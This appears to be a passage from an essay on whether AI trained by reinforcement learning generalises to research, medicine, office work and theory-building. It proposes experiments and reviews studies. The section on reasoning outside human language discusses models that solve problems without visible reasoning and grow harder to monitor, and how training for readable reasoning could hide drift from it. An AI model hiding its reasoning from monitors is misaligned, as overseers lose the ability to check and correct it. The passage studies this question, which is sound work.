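The agents did all the engineering themselves. They fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

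The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own and then abandoned them too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The author who reviewed it called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unused.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. A copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

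This matters for the dispute over rewards, because a judge that recognizes good research could supply the reward for training a better researcher. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether they have found such a judge. Both papers were bad, so a judge that rejects everything would have done equally well. Testing the judge on a mix of strong and weak human-written papers would settle this quickly.

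Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, had already argued that AI will spread slowly, though the team published most of its records so others could check its judgment. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways.

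Both experiments used models from mid-2026, older than the ones that produced that autumn's proofs. Still, these models could handle the engineering but were bad at judging when to give up on an idea, a skill that a reward for correct answers doesn't directly teach.

### Results where feedback is slow or contested

A proper test would compare the outcomes of AI plans and expert plans. A health service could randomly assign clinics to follow one or the other for three years, with the measure of success fixed in advance. If AI plans did better in medicine, teaching and business soon after AI surpassed people in mathematics, Amodei's expectation that RL will generalize would look right. If AI improved in those fields only as fast as results came in, the skeptics' account of feedback would look more plausible.

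Judging a record of successes also requires counting the failures. If 1,000 AI-run investment funds each had an even chance of beating the market in any given year, about one would beat it ten years in a row by luck. A company that publicized only that fund would seem to have a superhuman investor.

Nobody has run such a trial at the necessary scale. Better evidence exists on ordinary office work that no program can grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own organization, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, Epoch AI reported that the newer Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but that no model had fully met the standard on any task.

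A rise of 17 points in a few weeks shows that abilities outside mathematics can improve quickly. But a score of 100% would only mean that a model works as well as Epoch AI expects its employees to, so this test can't detect superhuman performance.

### New questions and theories

To test Ord's objection, a journal could collect research questions from models and from mathematicians in the same month, remove the names and publish them together. Five years later, it would count how many from each group had led to work that other people used. Ord would expect the human questions to do much better, while Gowers would expect AI to catch up soon. The main confound is that a company could make its own model's questions important by setting 10,000 agents to work on them.

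The journal would also need a count of the bad questions. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) places discoveries on a narrow frontier of statements that the data makes plausible but doesn't settle. Most statements near this frontier are false, and the paper derives a limit on how much discovery a model can produce there relative to its false conjectures. If a model proposes 1,000 theories and one is right, whoever identifies that one has done most of the work.

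The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan wants to judge AI theories by how simple they are and how much they explain, as well as by how accurately they predict. His view draws on an experiment in which he and colleagues gave a model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. As 张 recounts, the model learned something about the orbits, but the laws it produced were wrong and differed from one system to the next. Mullainathan is more impressed by the unit-distance result. He considers it a real conceptual advance because the model that produced it introduced small new abstractions, though it combined them with ideas already in the literature.

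### Reasoning outside human language

Silver and Sutton expected systems that learn from experience to find better ways of thinking than human language. To test this, researchers could take an RL-trained model's correct solutions, rewrite the reasoning in plain English while keeping every step a reader can identify, and have the model finish each problem from the rewritten version. If its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, the original text must have contained something that the rewrite lost. Researchers could also delete the passages that no reader can follow, and if accuracy stayed the same, those passages were not helping the model solve the problems.

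An early sign came in 2025, when DeepSeek found that R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning and that rewarding a model for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

That finding fits Silver and Sutton's prediction but doesn't confirm it. A model may be taking familiar steps without writing them down, as a person does when multiplying two numbers silently. Better pretraining could produce this ability without any RL. Developers also often train models to write readable reasoning, which would hide a tendency to drift away from it. The best evidence would be a model that nobody had trained to write readable reasoning, and whose strange reasoning solved problems that reasoning in ordinary language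 couldn't solve with the same computation.

### Experts who change their practice

Go players can't use a computer during a tournament, so their improvement after AlphaGo was their own. Mathematicians can keep asking the AI for help, so if they prove more theorems after 2026, that may show only that they have a better tool.

An experiment could test whether mathematicians learn reusable ideas from an AI proof or only an answer. Half of a group of mathematicians would spend a month studying an AI proof, while the other half studied a recent human proof of similar difficulty. Both groups would then work on new problems without AI. If the first group used the AI's ideas in places where the proof had not, they would have learned more than an answer. The comparison with a human proof is important because any famous result attracts attention and money.

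The work of Bloom and three colleagues on sums and products is the clearest case so far of mathematicians taking up an idea close to one of AI's ideas. The Riemann proof is too recent to judge. There is less evidence from AI research. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the authors who rejected the agents' papers found a few of the minor results interesting. One was that training a model on the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more widely. The finding is useful, but nobody has yet shown that it changed how anyone does research.
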